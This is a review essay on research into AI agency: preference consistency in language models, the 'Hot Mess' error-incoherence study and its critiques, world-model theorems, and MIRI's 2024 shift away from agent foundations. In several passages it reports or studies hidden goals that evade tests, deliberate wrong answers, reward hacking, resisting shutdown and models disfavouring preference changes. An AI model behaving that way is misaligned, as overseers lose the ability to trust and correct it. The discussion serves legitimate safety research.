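Researchers have mostly tested language models for consistency rather than agency. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, with instructions to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.

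To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave every outcome x a utility that varies around an average μₓ with a standard deviation σₓ. A model should then choose x over y with probability

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If x leads by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The larger models fitted this description better. Random answers would produce a cycle among three outcomes a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1% of triples. Larger models also valued a gamble at closer to its expected utility, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires, even when they had to estimate the odds themselves, as with a future election. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the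 highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this if asked directly. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which their preferences had changed, but Mazeika and colleagues point out that this does not show that they would resist such a change.

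These results are good evidence that the models' answers follow a stable ranking, but weaker evidence that the models have goals. The study relies mainly on what models say they prefer, and a system that ranked descriptions by how pleasant they sound would also produce very few cycles. Combining the two orders also hides some inconsistency. A model that always answers "A" would appear indifferent between the outcomes when it is actually responding to the letter. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* looks at this kind of sensitivity across several model families.

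In that 2026 study, the researchers asked each question in a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so that a model's only context was the question's wording.

The forced choice also makes preferential gaps hard to detect, because a model with a gap between Thornley's egg and album would still have to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues took more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences, but indecisive answers can mean either indifference or a gap. Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option could distinguish the two.

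### Systematic and random errors

A system with a stable ranking of outcomes may still be bad at bringing them about. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how AI models fail. A model might consistently pursue the wrong goal, or it might be a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal at all. To distinguish the two, they split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

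Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error.

Suppose three controllers are each meant to keep a room at 20 degrees. The first produces 17 degrees every day, so its error is 9 and its incoherence is 0. The second alternates between 17 and 23, so its error is also 9 but its incoherence is 1. The third alternates between 19.1 and 21.1. Its error is only 1.01, but its incoherence is 0.99 because nearly all of that error is variance.

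The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Within a single question, the longer half of the attempts was about as accurate as the shorter half but clearly more incoherent.

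On easy questions, errors became less incoherent as Qwen3 models increased in size, up to 32 billion parameters. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function step by step. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

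Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They think this makes it relatively more important to study badly specified goals and *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

Critics objected that the measure doesn't support this conclusion. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. This model counts as highly incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, but it makes so few errors that its incoherence is no reason to think it couldn't pursue a harmful goal. A rock, or a broken model that always gives the same answer, would count as perfectly coherent. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until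 someone specifies what the rock should be doing. The point about small errors still stands, because the measure gives the proportion of error due to variance and not the total amount of error.

The same critique objects that the paper assumes AI systems don't hide their real goals. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a system that did would keep producing a particular unwanted outcome, which would show up as bias. That is right if the system acts on its hidden goal during the test, but these experiments would not reveal a system that answered science questions correctly while waiting for a better opportunity. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks involved little or no misspecification of the training goal. Where the goal is misspecified, they worry that the resulting bias will come to dominate as models get better at everything else.

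The finding about long reasoning has a different weakness. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion. Harder questions take longer, and they may also produce less consistent answers however long the reasoning is. Comparing attempts at the same question removes much of this problem, but an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause incoherence by itself. A further critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

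Some incoherence is also easy to remove. Averaging several attempts leaves the bias unchanged and divides the variance by the number of attempts. The researchers confirmed this with o4-mini. If bias² and variance are both 1, incoherence is 0.5, and averaging four attempts reduces it to 0.2. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file usually can't undo that and try again.

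The two studies measured different things, so they don't necessarily disagree about whether larger models are more coherent. Mazeika and colleagues asked for one-letter answers to short questions, which are more like the easy questions on which larger Qwen3 models became more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues let Sonnet 4 answer freely about its own disconnection, it gave a different answer almost every time.

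Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies. The *time horizon*, which Levine recommends as a measure until there is a good definition of agency, gives some idea of the change. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the hardest tasks that the system completes in about half its attempts. On software tasks, time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster recently, reaching about sixteen hours by May 2026. A model could not finish such long tasks if its random errors accumulated, so newer models must be avoiding or correcting many of them. The time horizon does not measure whether the remaining errors are systematic or random.

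## What competence across many tasks forces an agent to contain, 1970 to 2026

A long time horizon is evidence that a system can get things done, but not of how it does them. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. One structure he suggested has a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. The answer matters for safety because a system built this way could pursue its goal competently in situations nobody has tested, whereas a collection of habits would be more likely to fail there.

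The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table, which lists every series of observations an agent could receive and the action to take after each. A table copied from a brilliant agent's policy would behave just as well as the agent without searching for anything. The usual answer is that such a table is too large to arise. A controller that reads "rise" or "fall" once a minute could receive any of 2³⁰⁰ series of readings in five hours, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anything that performs well for that long must be more compact than a table.

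Garrabrant also answered that something had to fill in the table, and that process may have contained an agent. His conjecture therefore allows the structure to be in a system's history instead of in the system itself. A wasp that mechanically repeats one routine may not do any searching, but evolution, which is a search process, produced the routine. Allowing for history makes the conjecture easier to believe but less useful to an engineer who wants to know what is inside a particular network.

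Compactness alone doesn't guarantee agent structure either. A robot that always follows the left-hand wall will get through any loop-free maze, and its rule fits in one line. We can infer something about a system's internal structure from its success only if the tasks are varied enough that rules like this one fail.

### The good regulator theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that success requires a model used only one task. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, studied a regulator that responds to events in a system, as a control tower responds to aircraft. The event s and the response r together determine an outcome z. Regulation is successful, in their sense, if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible:

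H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same thing happens every time. Suppose the weather is freezing or mild and a heater runs on high or low. The room is warm if the heater runs on high in freezing weather or on low in mild weather. It is cold if the heater runs on low in freezing weather, and hot if the heater runs on high in mild weather. A regulator that matches the heater to the weather always produces a warm room, so the entropy of the outcomes is zero.

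Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same event in the same way. Suppose a best regulator sometimes gave two responses to one event, with different outcomes. If it used the response with the more likely outcome more often, the outcome probabilities would become more unequal and the entropy of the outcomes would fall, so the original regulator couldn't have been the best. All of a best regulator's responses to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest regulator uses just one of them. Conant and Ashby called the resulting function from events to responses a model of the system. They concluded that the brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment.

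The theorem is much weaker than that conclusion, because the function may be constant. If the room is so well insulated that the low setting keeps it warm in any weather, the simplest best regulator always leaves the heater on low, and by this definition it is a model of the weather. A regulator can also minimize entropy without keeping the room warm, since a room that is always at 5 degrees has an entropy of zero. Conant and Ashby pointed out that equally good but more complicated regulators need not be models. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that their definition fits systems that use no internal model, and that the theorem therefore provides no evidence that such models are necessary. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extended the result to regulators with imperfect knowledge and to outcomes that involve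 chance.

### From a question to a conjecture

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed a broader programme based on theorems that describe what kind of agent a process such as evolution, training or market competition will favour in a wide class of environments. Wentworth wanted to learn an agent's "type signature", meaning what kinds of things its goals and world model are and how they fit together.

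Each theorem may cover only a small part of this. His own result about agents that resemble committees, for example, concerns the form of their goals but not their world models. *Selection Theorems* acknowledges that this result and the coherence theorems don't deal with selection directly. They show that some other strategy would do better, but somebody still has to argue that evolution or training will find it.

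Alex Altair led a team of six that tried to make Garrabrant's question precise. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), he describes *optimization* as steering the world towards outcomes it would not otherwise have reached. The narrower the target a system hits, the more it optimizes, and a *robust* optimizer does this across a wide range of environments. The structure he expects to find has a world model that learns from observations, a planner that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values that ranks those results. His proposal has four steps:

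1. Run every policy in some class in every environment in another class, up to time t.
2. Keep the policies whose overall performance is within ε of the ideal.
3. Discard those whose description is longer than ℓ. This removes the lookup tables, as long as ℓ leaves room for at least one real agent.
4. Find the least amount of agent structure, f(t, ε, ℓ), that any remaining policy can have.

Altair hopes that f rises towards its maximum as t grows and as ε and ℓ shrink. Someone who knew a network's size, running time and performance could then work out how much agent structure it must contain. Nobody has yet defined "amount of agent structure", so the claim cannot be proved as it stands. Altair's research group Dovetail calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" on its page *Agent structure problem*. Altair would find a disproof just as exciting, since finding a policy that performed superbly with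 no agent structure would also make agents less confusing.

One of the weaker results on Altair's wish list is that policies that perform well contain a model of their environment. Researchers have since proved several theorems of this kind.

### The point at which an agent switches

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind studied agents that keep succeeding when someone changes how their environment works, which an ordinary thermostat does not do. Levine explains their method with an agent that chooses between two treatments.

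Treatment A helps only patients who lack a hidden condition, and it cures 60% of them. Treatment B helps only patients who have the condition, and the experimenters want to find out what cure rate x the agent's choices imply for B. They select patients so that a fraction α have the condition, tell the agent what α is, and see which treatment it picks as they raise α. The two treatments are equally good when

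0.6 × (1 − α) = x × α.

If the agent switches from A to B at α = 0.4, then 0.36 = 0.4x, so the agent is acting as though B cures 90% of the patients it can help. The experimenters learn this without asking the agent about B or looking inside it.

A slightly suboptimal agent gives a less exact answer. If its cure rate can be up to 0.03 below the best available, it could switch anywhere between α = 0.38 and α = 0.42, and the estimate for B could then be anything from 0.83 to 0.98.

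Richens and Everitt repeated this trick with many pairs of interventions, each of which adds an equation. In their theorem, an intervention replaces the value of a variable in the environment or hides some observations from the agent. The agent learns which intervention is in force and responds with a policy. If its regret is at most δ under every intervention, its responses determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model's error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem covers almost all environments of the kind they consider, with exceptions such as those where two effects cancel exactly. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables the agent is uncertain about, so the agent has no long chains of consequences to plan for.

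### Either-or goals

The next theorem concerns planning over many steps. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and a fixed probability P that a given action in state s leads to state s′. The agent can see the current state and can reach any state from any other through some series of actions. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of all these transition probabilities. This narrow definition is useful because people also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

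A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its *depth*. They can also form alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal of at most that depth

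P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy succeeds).

If the best policy succeeds half the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time.

To extract P, one gives the agent an either-or goal. Suppose it must press a heater's button ten times, and each press warms the room with probability 0.7. Its first move commits it to either "at most r of the ten presses will warm the room" or "more than r will". For r = 6, the chance of "more than 6" is about 65%, so a perfect agent chooses that. For r = 7, the chance of "at most 7" is about 62%, so it switches to that option. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can infer that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More presses would give a narrower range.

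An imperfect agent may change sides at a slightly different value of r. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ nevertheless satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, this bound gives:

| Depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error bound of 0.75 rules nothing out when P is 0.5. But at depth 1,001, even an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy must have a fairly accurate model. The proof requires the agent to be competent only at a small set of either-or goals, not at every possible goal.

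The bound is weakest for rare accidents. If P is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times P. An agent can therefore be competent at long tasks without having learned how often a rare disaster happens.

Agents that care only about the next step need no such model. To warm the room within a minute, a controller only has to know which switch position is more likely to do it, and it makes the same choice whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues proved that one can't infer anything about the size of the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for such immediate goals. This explains why a constant response could be enough for Conant and Ashby's regulator.

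### Testing the extraction

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make some agents more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. A simplified version of the algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. That error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall stayed within 0.04.

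They see a use for this in safety. Some proposals for controlling AI require an accurate model of the world to check an agent's plans, and such a model may be hard to build when the agent understands the world better than people do. In principle, people could extract the model from the agent, and it would get more accurate as the agent became more capable. In practice, this is hard to do at scale. The test environment has 2,000 transition probabilities, and the algorithm needs a series of questions for each. An environment with a million states and five actions has five trillion. The 2024 theorem assumes unlimited exact access to the agent's policy, and Levine lists a related open problem, which is how many experiments are enough when each one returns a single action.

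The two theorems also differ in what the agent must know. Suppose the agent's description of each state includes both whether it is raining and whether the pavement is wet. To pursue new goals in the same street, the agent needs to know how often rain and wet pavement occur together. It needs to know which causes which only to cope with changes to the street, such as somebody hosing the pavement. Adapting to changed environments therefore takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

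### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that cannot fully observe the state of the world. Allowing random choice reduces accuracy somewhat and requires a δ below one half, because an agent with a δ of exactly one half could answer every either-or goal by tossing a coin, and nothing could be learned from its answers.

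The result for hidden states holds even in a world where every state looks the same, so that the agent never knows where it is. This is because the goals refer to the true states and set no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually press the button in the right state ten times, whether or not it notices. Only its first decision, between "at most r" and "more than r", requires intelligence, and for that it must act as if it knew P. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in this world could be optimal without knowing anything about P.

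Cifuentes also simplified the questions so that each compares only two sequences of results, whereas "at most 7 of 10" covers many. If an agent would rather bet on one warm minute than on four failures in a row, but would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one warm minute, then P is greater than (1 − P)⁴ and less than (1 − P)³, which puts it between about 0.28 and 0.32. With such pairs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

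*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) dealt with hidden states differently and showed that low average regret can require memory. Suppose a controller reads 18 degrees, and its history shows whether it has a heater or an air conditioner. It must bet on whether switching on will raise the reading, which has a probability of 0.85 with the heater and 0.15 with the air conditioner. A controller that remembers its history can win 85% of these bets, but one whose memory is the same in both cases must bet the same way in both, so it wins only half if the cases are equally common. An agent whose average regret is low enough must therefore remember the difference. Earlier theory had shown that such memory is sufficient for good decisions, but not that it is necessary.

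Nayebi estimates the probabilities an agent acts on by offering it a choice between betting on an event and holding a lottery ticket with known odds, much as Savage did with his raffle. A single even bet shows only whether the probability is above or below one half. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that never chooses wrongly, the typical error in the estimate is at most 0.05.

His theorems require good performance on average rather than on every task, which suits real systems better. They also show a limit of this approach. Suppose a light comes on half the time whether or not someone presses a button. The button may do nothing, or it may reverse whatever the light was going to do. An agent can know every transition probability exactly without knowing which is true, so nobody can learn from its policy whether the light would have stayed off if no one had pressed the button. No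 theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw a distinction that its tasks never test.

### Competence in patches

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that if an agent is suboptimal and its choices depend only on its goal and the current state, then no failure rate δ below 1 holds for it at every depth n. Small shortfalls can multiply, so an agent that does 90% as well as possible on each of 50 independent parts of a task does only about 0.5% as well as possible on the whole. The bound of Richens and colleagues still holds at any depth where the agent is competent, but δ cannot stay fixed below 1 for such an agent as n grows without limit.

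Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their bound on the error is about 0.09 at depth 10, 0.04 at depth 101 and 0.03 at depth 1,001. This is tighter than the 2025 bound on short tasks, but it levels off at about 0.03 because part of the error depends only on δ and P. A guarantee that covers only some transitions can still be enough for web agents, since a whole task may depend on one step such as logging in. A serious limitation is that the certifying algorithm checks the agent's answers against the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability.

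The variety of goals matters as much as their depth. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much an observer with no prior knowledge learns about an environment from an optimal policy for a single reward. With n states and m actions, the observer learns exactly n log m bits. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, far too few to specify the environment's 2,000 transition probabilities with any accuracy, so an agent can perform one task perfectly while containing little information about its world.

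### What the extracted model leaves open

None of these theorems answers Garrabrant's question, because the lookup table satisfies them too. A table that gave good actions for every goal and history would also switch its choice at the right value of r, so anyone could extract the transition probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. A trained network might store it as an explicit simulation or spread it over thousands of separate rules. The theorems still give researchers who examine networks a reason to look for it, since whatever determines a network's policy must be somewhere in the network.

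The theorems also require the questioner to know the agent's goal. Suppose a controller keeps its output off. Its goal may be a warm room, with a model in which the wire leads to an air conditioner, or a cold room, with a model in which the wire leads to a heater. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) makes the general point that different combinations of rewards and transition probabilities can share one optimal policy. Levine adds that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone.

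In the 2025 theorem, the goal is an instruction, and the agent's competence shows that it is following that instruction. This assumption is reasonable for a robot that does what it is told. The method is least reliable for the systems that most worry alignment researchers, such as those that secretly pursue another goal or give wrong answers on purpose. These systems do not meet the assumption, so the model extracted from them could be wrong.

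Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm also works on an honest agent that is mistaken, as long as the agent is competent by the standards of its own world model. The algorithm then returns that model, errors included. Unlike Savage's theorem, this result doesn't require a complete ranking of all the agent's options, and it assumes much less about how rational the agent is.

### Whose concepts the model uses

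The 2025 algorithm finds the probabilities of moving between states that somebody has already listed. An agent's own model might divide the world quite differently, and people could then extract accurate predictions without understanding what the agent's goals refer to. Whether two good models of the same world must share any concepts is a separate mathematical problem.

John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of *natural latents* gives conditions under which they must. Suppose a hundred thermometers hang in a room, each with its own small random error. The room's temperature has two properties. Given the temperature, the readings on the left side of the room carry no further information about those on the right. The readings from either side alone are also enough to work out the temperature almost exactly. A variable with both properties is a natural latent.

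Now suppose another agent makes the same predictions but explains them with a strange variable Y, which also has the first property, so the two sides are independent given Y. Each side determines the temperature, so if the temperature could still vary once Y was known, the two sides would vary together, which contradicts their independence. Y must therefore determine the temperature, so the other agent's concept contains ours. If Y has both properties, each concept can be translated into the other. Wentworth and Lorell proved a version of this result for conditions that hold only approximately. It doesn't follow that everything people care about is a natural latent, or that a trained network represents the natural latents that exist in a form anyone can find.

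In *condensation*, Sam Eisenstat approaches the same problem through probability theory, asking how an agent's concepts form from the internal state it uses to make predictions.

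## Whether agency can be understood without experiments, 2024 to 2026

Most agent theorists don't run experiments, and only a few of their results have been tested. Richens and colleagues, for example, tested their extraction algorithm on trained agents. Researchers disagree about whether agent theory needs more tests like this or can rely on mathematics alone. They also disagree about whether there is time to finish the theory, and several of them lost their jobs in 2024 because of that disagreement.

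### MIRI parts with its theorists

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it had changed its strategy during 2023 to put policy first. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and to support this it wanted to explain the danger to the public. Research would probably come after both. MIRI had changed course before. Its founders started it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It made agent theory its focus in 2013, then shifted to a set of more engineering-heavy projects in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that these projects had "largely failed".

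MIRI adopted the new strategy mostly because it thought time was short. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023 the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence in nine years. MIRI doubted that anyone would solve alignment by then. Politicians were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking his guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still considered its policy work very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of.

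Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent theory could help produce frameworks for regulators. A commenter objected that slow progress so far was weak evidence about the future, since perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that light supposedly travels through, because they shared a mistaken belief in absolute rest. Progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that belief. The example shows that a stalled field can suddenly progress, but not how often this happens, and an organisation that expects to have nine years can't wait long to find out.

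In June MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group with its own funding under MIRI's sponsorship, but decided against both. A shortage of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision, since in December MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. However, it didn't know whether the donors who had supported its alignment research would also pay for policy work.

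According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the halt should last long enough for the world to find a realistic way forward. A reader of MIRI's June announcement pointed out that a pause is only useful if somebody spends the extra time on the problem, and wondered why MIRI wouldn't at least sponsor the people who did. Soares and Yudkowsky think people should first make themselves more intelligent, for example by uploading their minds to computers, and leave alignment to their smarter successors. The reader's answer to such plans was that the successors would want as much earlier work as possible.

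MIRI gave up on the work because it was slow, which is not evidence that the work was mistaken. A MIRI employee, speaking personally during the 2025 fundraiser, still called the team "a slam dunk at the time". The same employee thought MIRI's 2020 and 2021 research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that he had been out of a job for over a month, had no grant yet, and was asking readers to support him directly. He planned to continue his work on tiling and trust in public because he thought secrecy had deprived MIRI's researchers of feedback and slowed them down. Few researchers work in this field. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which was based on about two hours of work per topic, gives rough estimates of three full-time researchers on Kosoy's agenda and between one and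 ten each on tiling agents and natural abstractions. It lists four funders for Kosoy's agenda: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), and two British government bodies, ARIA and the AI Security Institute. Altair's group Dovetail runs a fellowship, Kosoy has taken on students through the research programme PIBBSS, and LessWrong's index lists a 2026 conference on agent foundations at Carnegie Mellon University.

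### Altair's comparison with computability

People often ask Alex Altair what experiments he plans to run. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, posted on LessWrong in August 2025, he compares the question to asking why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He wants to understand something in the real world, as a scientist does, but he works almost entirely by reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. He believes this approach can succeed because agency, like computation, doesn't depend on what a system is made of.

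Altair thinks AI presents the reverse of a chemist's problem, which is to observe what substances do and find the laws behind it. In AI, people already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know what will follow from them, for example what fraction of AI systems will start to gather resources and resist shutdown. So he expects to find the answers in what people already know, much as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. He also sees practical obstacles to experiments. The powerful agents he is interested in don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment, and he doesn't think existing models show the behaviour he wants to explain.

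Altair's main precedent is the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first to get a prediction about itself, then does the opposite. The proof needs no experiment, and it covers machines that nobody had yet built. Altair adds that people invented general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before quantum computers existed.

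Altair doesn't claim that pure thought is enough. He thinks Archimedes could not have discovered the theory of computation, because nothing in Archimedes' life would have pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine, but that Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have if they had thought the world depended on it. He believes that people today have similarly ample experience of agents, so they lack understanding rather than data.

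### The objection from forgotten theories

The longest reply came from a self-described outsider to AI safety, who argued that successful theories are a selected sample, since people forget most of the elegant ones that led nowhere. Admirers of elegance like to cite Einstein's confidence in general relativity before astronomers had tested it, and the outsider thought they give this story too much weight because it is memorable. Computation may also be a lucky case. It has a simple mathematical definition, but many other intuitive ideas have resisted one, and Altair can't assume that agency has one too.

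The outsider also rejected the claim that there is nothing to test. Humans are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and anyone can question current AI models easily and repeatedly. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first dangerous AI, which may resemble them more than it resembles an ideal agent. Some of the missing information is also empirical. People fit the description of an agent in some respects but not others, and a practical theory has to identify which. Similarly, proving that an algorithm runs in polynomial time doesn't show that it is fast enough to be useful.

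Another commenter answered with examples of ideas that began in thought, including Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Turing machines, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an irregular crystal. The commenter pointed out that most experiments are also forgotten, and that a low success rate can be worth accepting if the successes are valuable enough. The outsider replied that scientists accepted such theories only after observations had corrected or confirmed them. A theorist who never checks can go on proving correct theorems about the wrong thing, whereas a failed experiment at least reveals that something is wrong.

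Einstein's case partly supports both sides. He didn't run the experiments himself, but as Wyeth noted in a later discussion, special relativity seems to have grown out of the finding that the speed of light is the same for all observers in steady motion. This precise result contradicted the existing theory. Altair's decades of ordinary experience with agents are also data, but they are much less likely to contradict a particular theorem clearly enough for him to notice.

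Altair then explained that by "experiments" he hadn't meant every kind of contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and he intends to apply his theory once it makes strong claims. After a little over three years he didn't have such a theory, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. Both sides want tests eventually. They still disagree about whether observations are also needed earlier, while people are choosing their concepts.

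A third commenter gave Kleiber's law as an example of how early observations can help. According to the law, an animal's energy use grows roughly as the ¾ power of its weight, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists noticed the pattern first, and Geoffrey West and others later derived it from the geometry of the networks that carry resources through the body. The commenter thought nobody knows whether agency will turn out to be like computation or like complex systems that people have to simulate and observe.

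### Turing's actual problem

Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this, recalling that Turing was answering a question in pure mathematics that David Hilbert had posed, and that his work on real machines came later. If so, he is an even better example of theory without experiments, but a poorer model for researchers who want a theory for a practical purpose. He also had an exact question, which most agent theorists lack.

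Another good reason to accept Turing's definition was that Alonzo Church and others had started from different ideas and arrived at the same set of computable functions. Definitions of agency have not converged in this way so far. Those now in use disagree even about whether a thermostat is an agent, and until several of them turn out to be equivalent, a theorem about one may not apply to what the others describe.

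The theory has produced a few predictions about current systems. One commenter compared it to string theory and complained that its supporters never offer any. Another replied that he had expected language models, without special training, to be reasonably good at predicting the outputs of random programs, the task for which Solomonoff designed his ideal predictor. Apparently they are. Peter Bloem has also found that training a model on a similar task first makes it better at predicting ordinary text. The commenter called the connection very loose. The connection also concerns only prediction, so it doesn't help explain the harder part of agency, how a system comes to have goals and act on them.

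### Are people really confused about agency?

Cole Wyeth, who proved several of the recent results about AIXI, questioned a different part of the case for the research. On 17 February 2026 he published *We are confused about agency*. The title is a slogan that he says people around MIRI use partly to show that they belong. They usually offer it as a reason to delay AI until somebody has done the necessary mathematics. Wyeth gave a 65% probability that the slogan is simply wrong. Being confused means lacking even the right concepts, and he pointed out that statistics, economics, game theory and computer science already share many powerful ones, such as probability.

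Wyeth compared agency to life. Biologists have general principles, such as evolution, and thermodynamics limits every organism. But living things also use a huge variety of mechanisms, which no single short theory describes. Wyeth expects the same of agents with limited computing power. He thinks that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but that the agents people can build may need different theories for different aspects of their behavior.

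For safety, Wyeth would rather concentrate on specific unsolved problems, such as how to build a powerful learning system whose knowledge people can read, and what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. Both are questions of trust, since people have to trust what the AI tells them and the AI has to trust people enough to accept their corrections. Demski's work fits this description well. Wyeth made an exception for Kosoy and Appel, who are working on agency as a whole, because he thinks they are good at it and that somebody should do it.

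A commenter named Richard replied that the slogan means the existing theory, expected utility maximization, has so many flaws that a much better one must exist, not that people have no theory. He noted that physicists before Einstein had useful equations for space and time, and that advising them to work only on the confusions that mattered for practical problems would have been a mistake. Wyeth answered that most scientific progress outside physics doesn't replace one elegant theory with another, and that AI safety is an engineering problem with a definite goal. Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. Wyeth agreed that any such theory should, but said this doesn't show that one exists.

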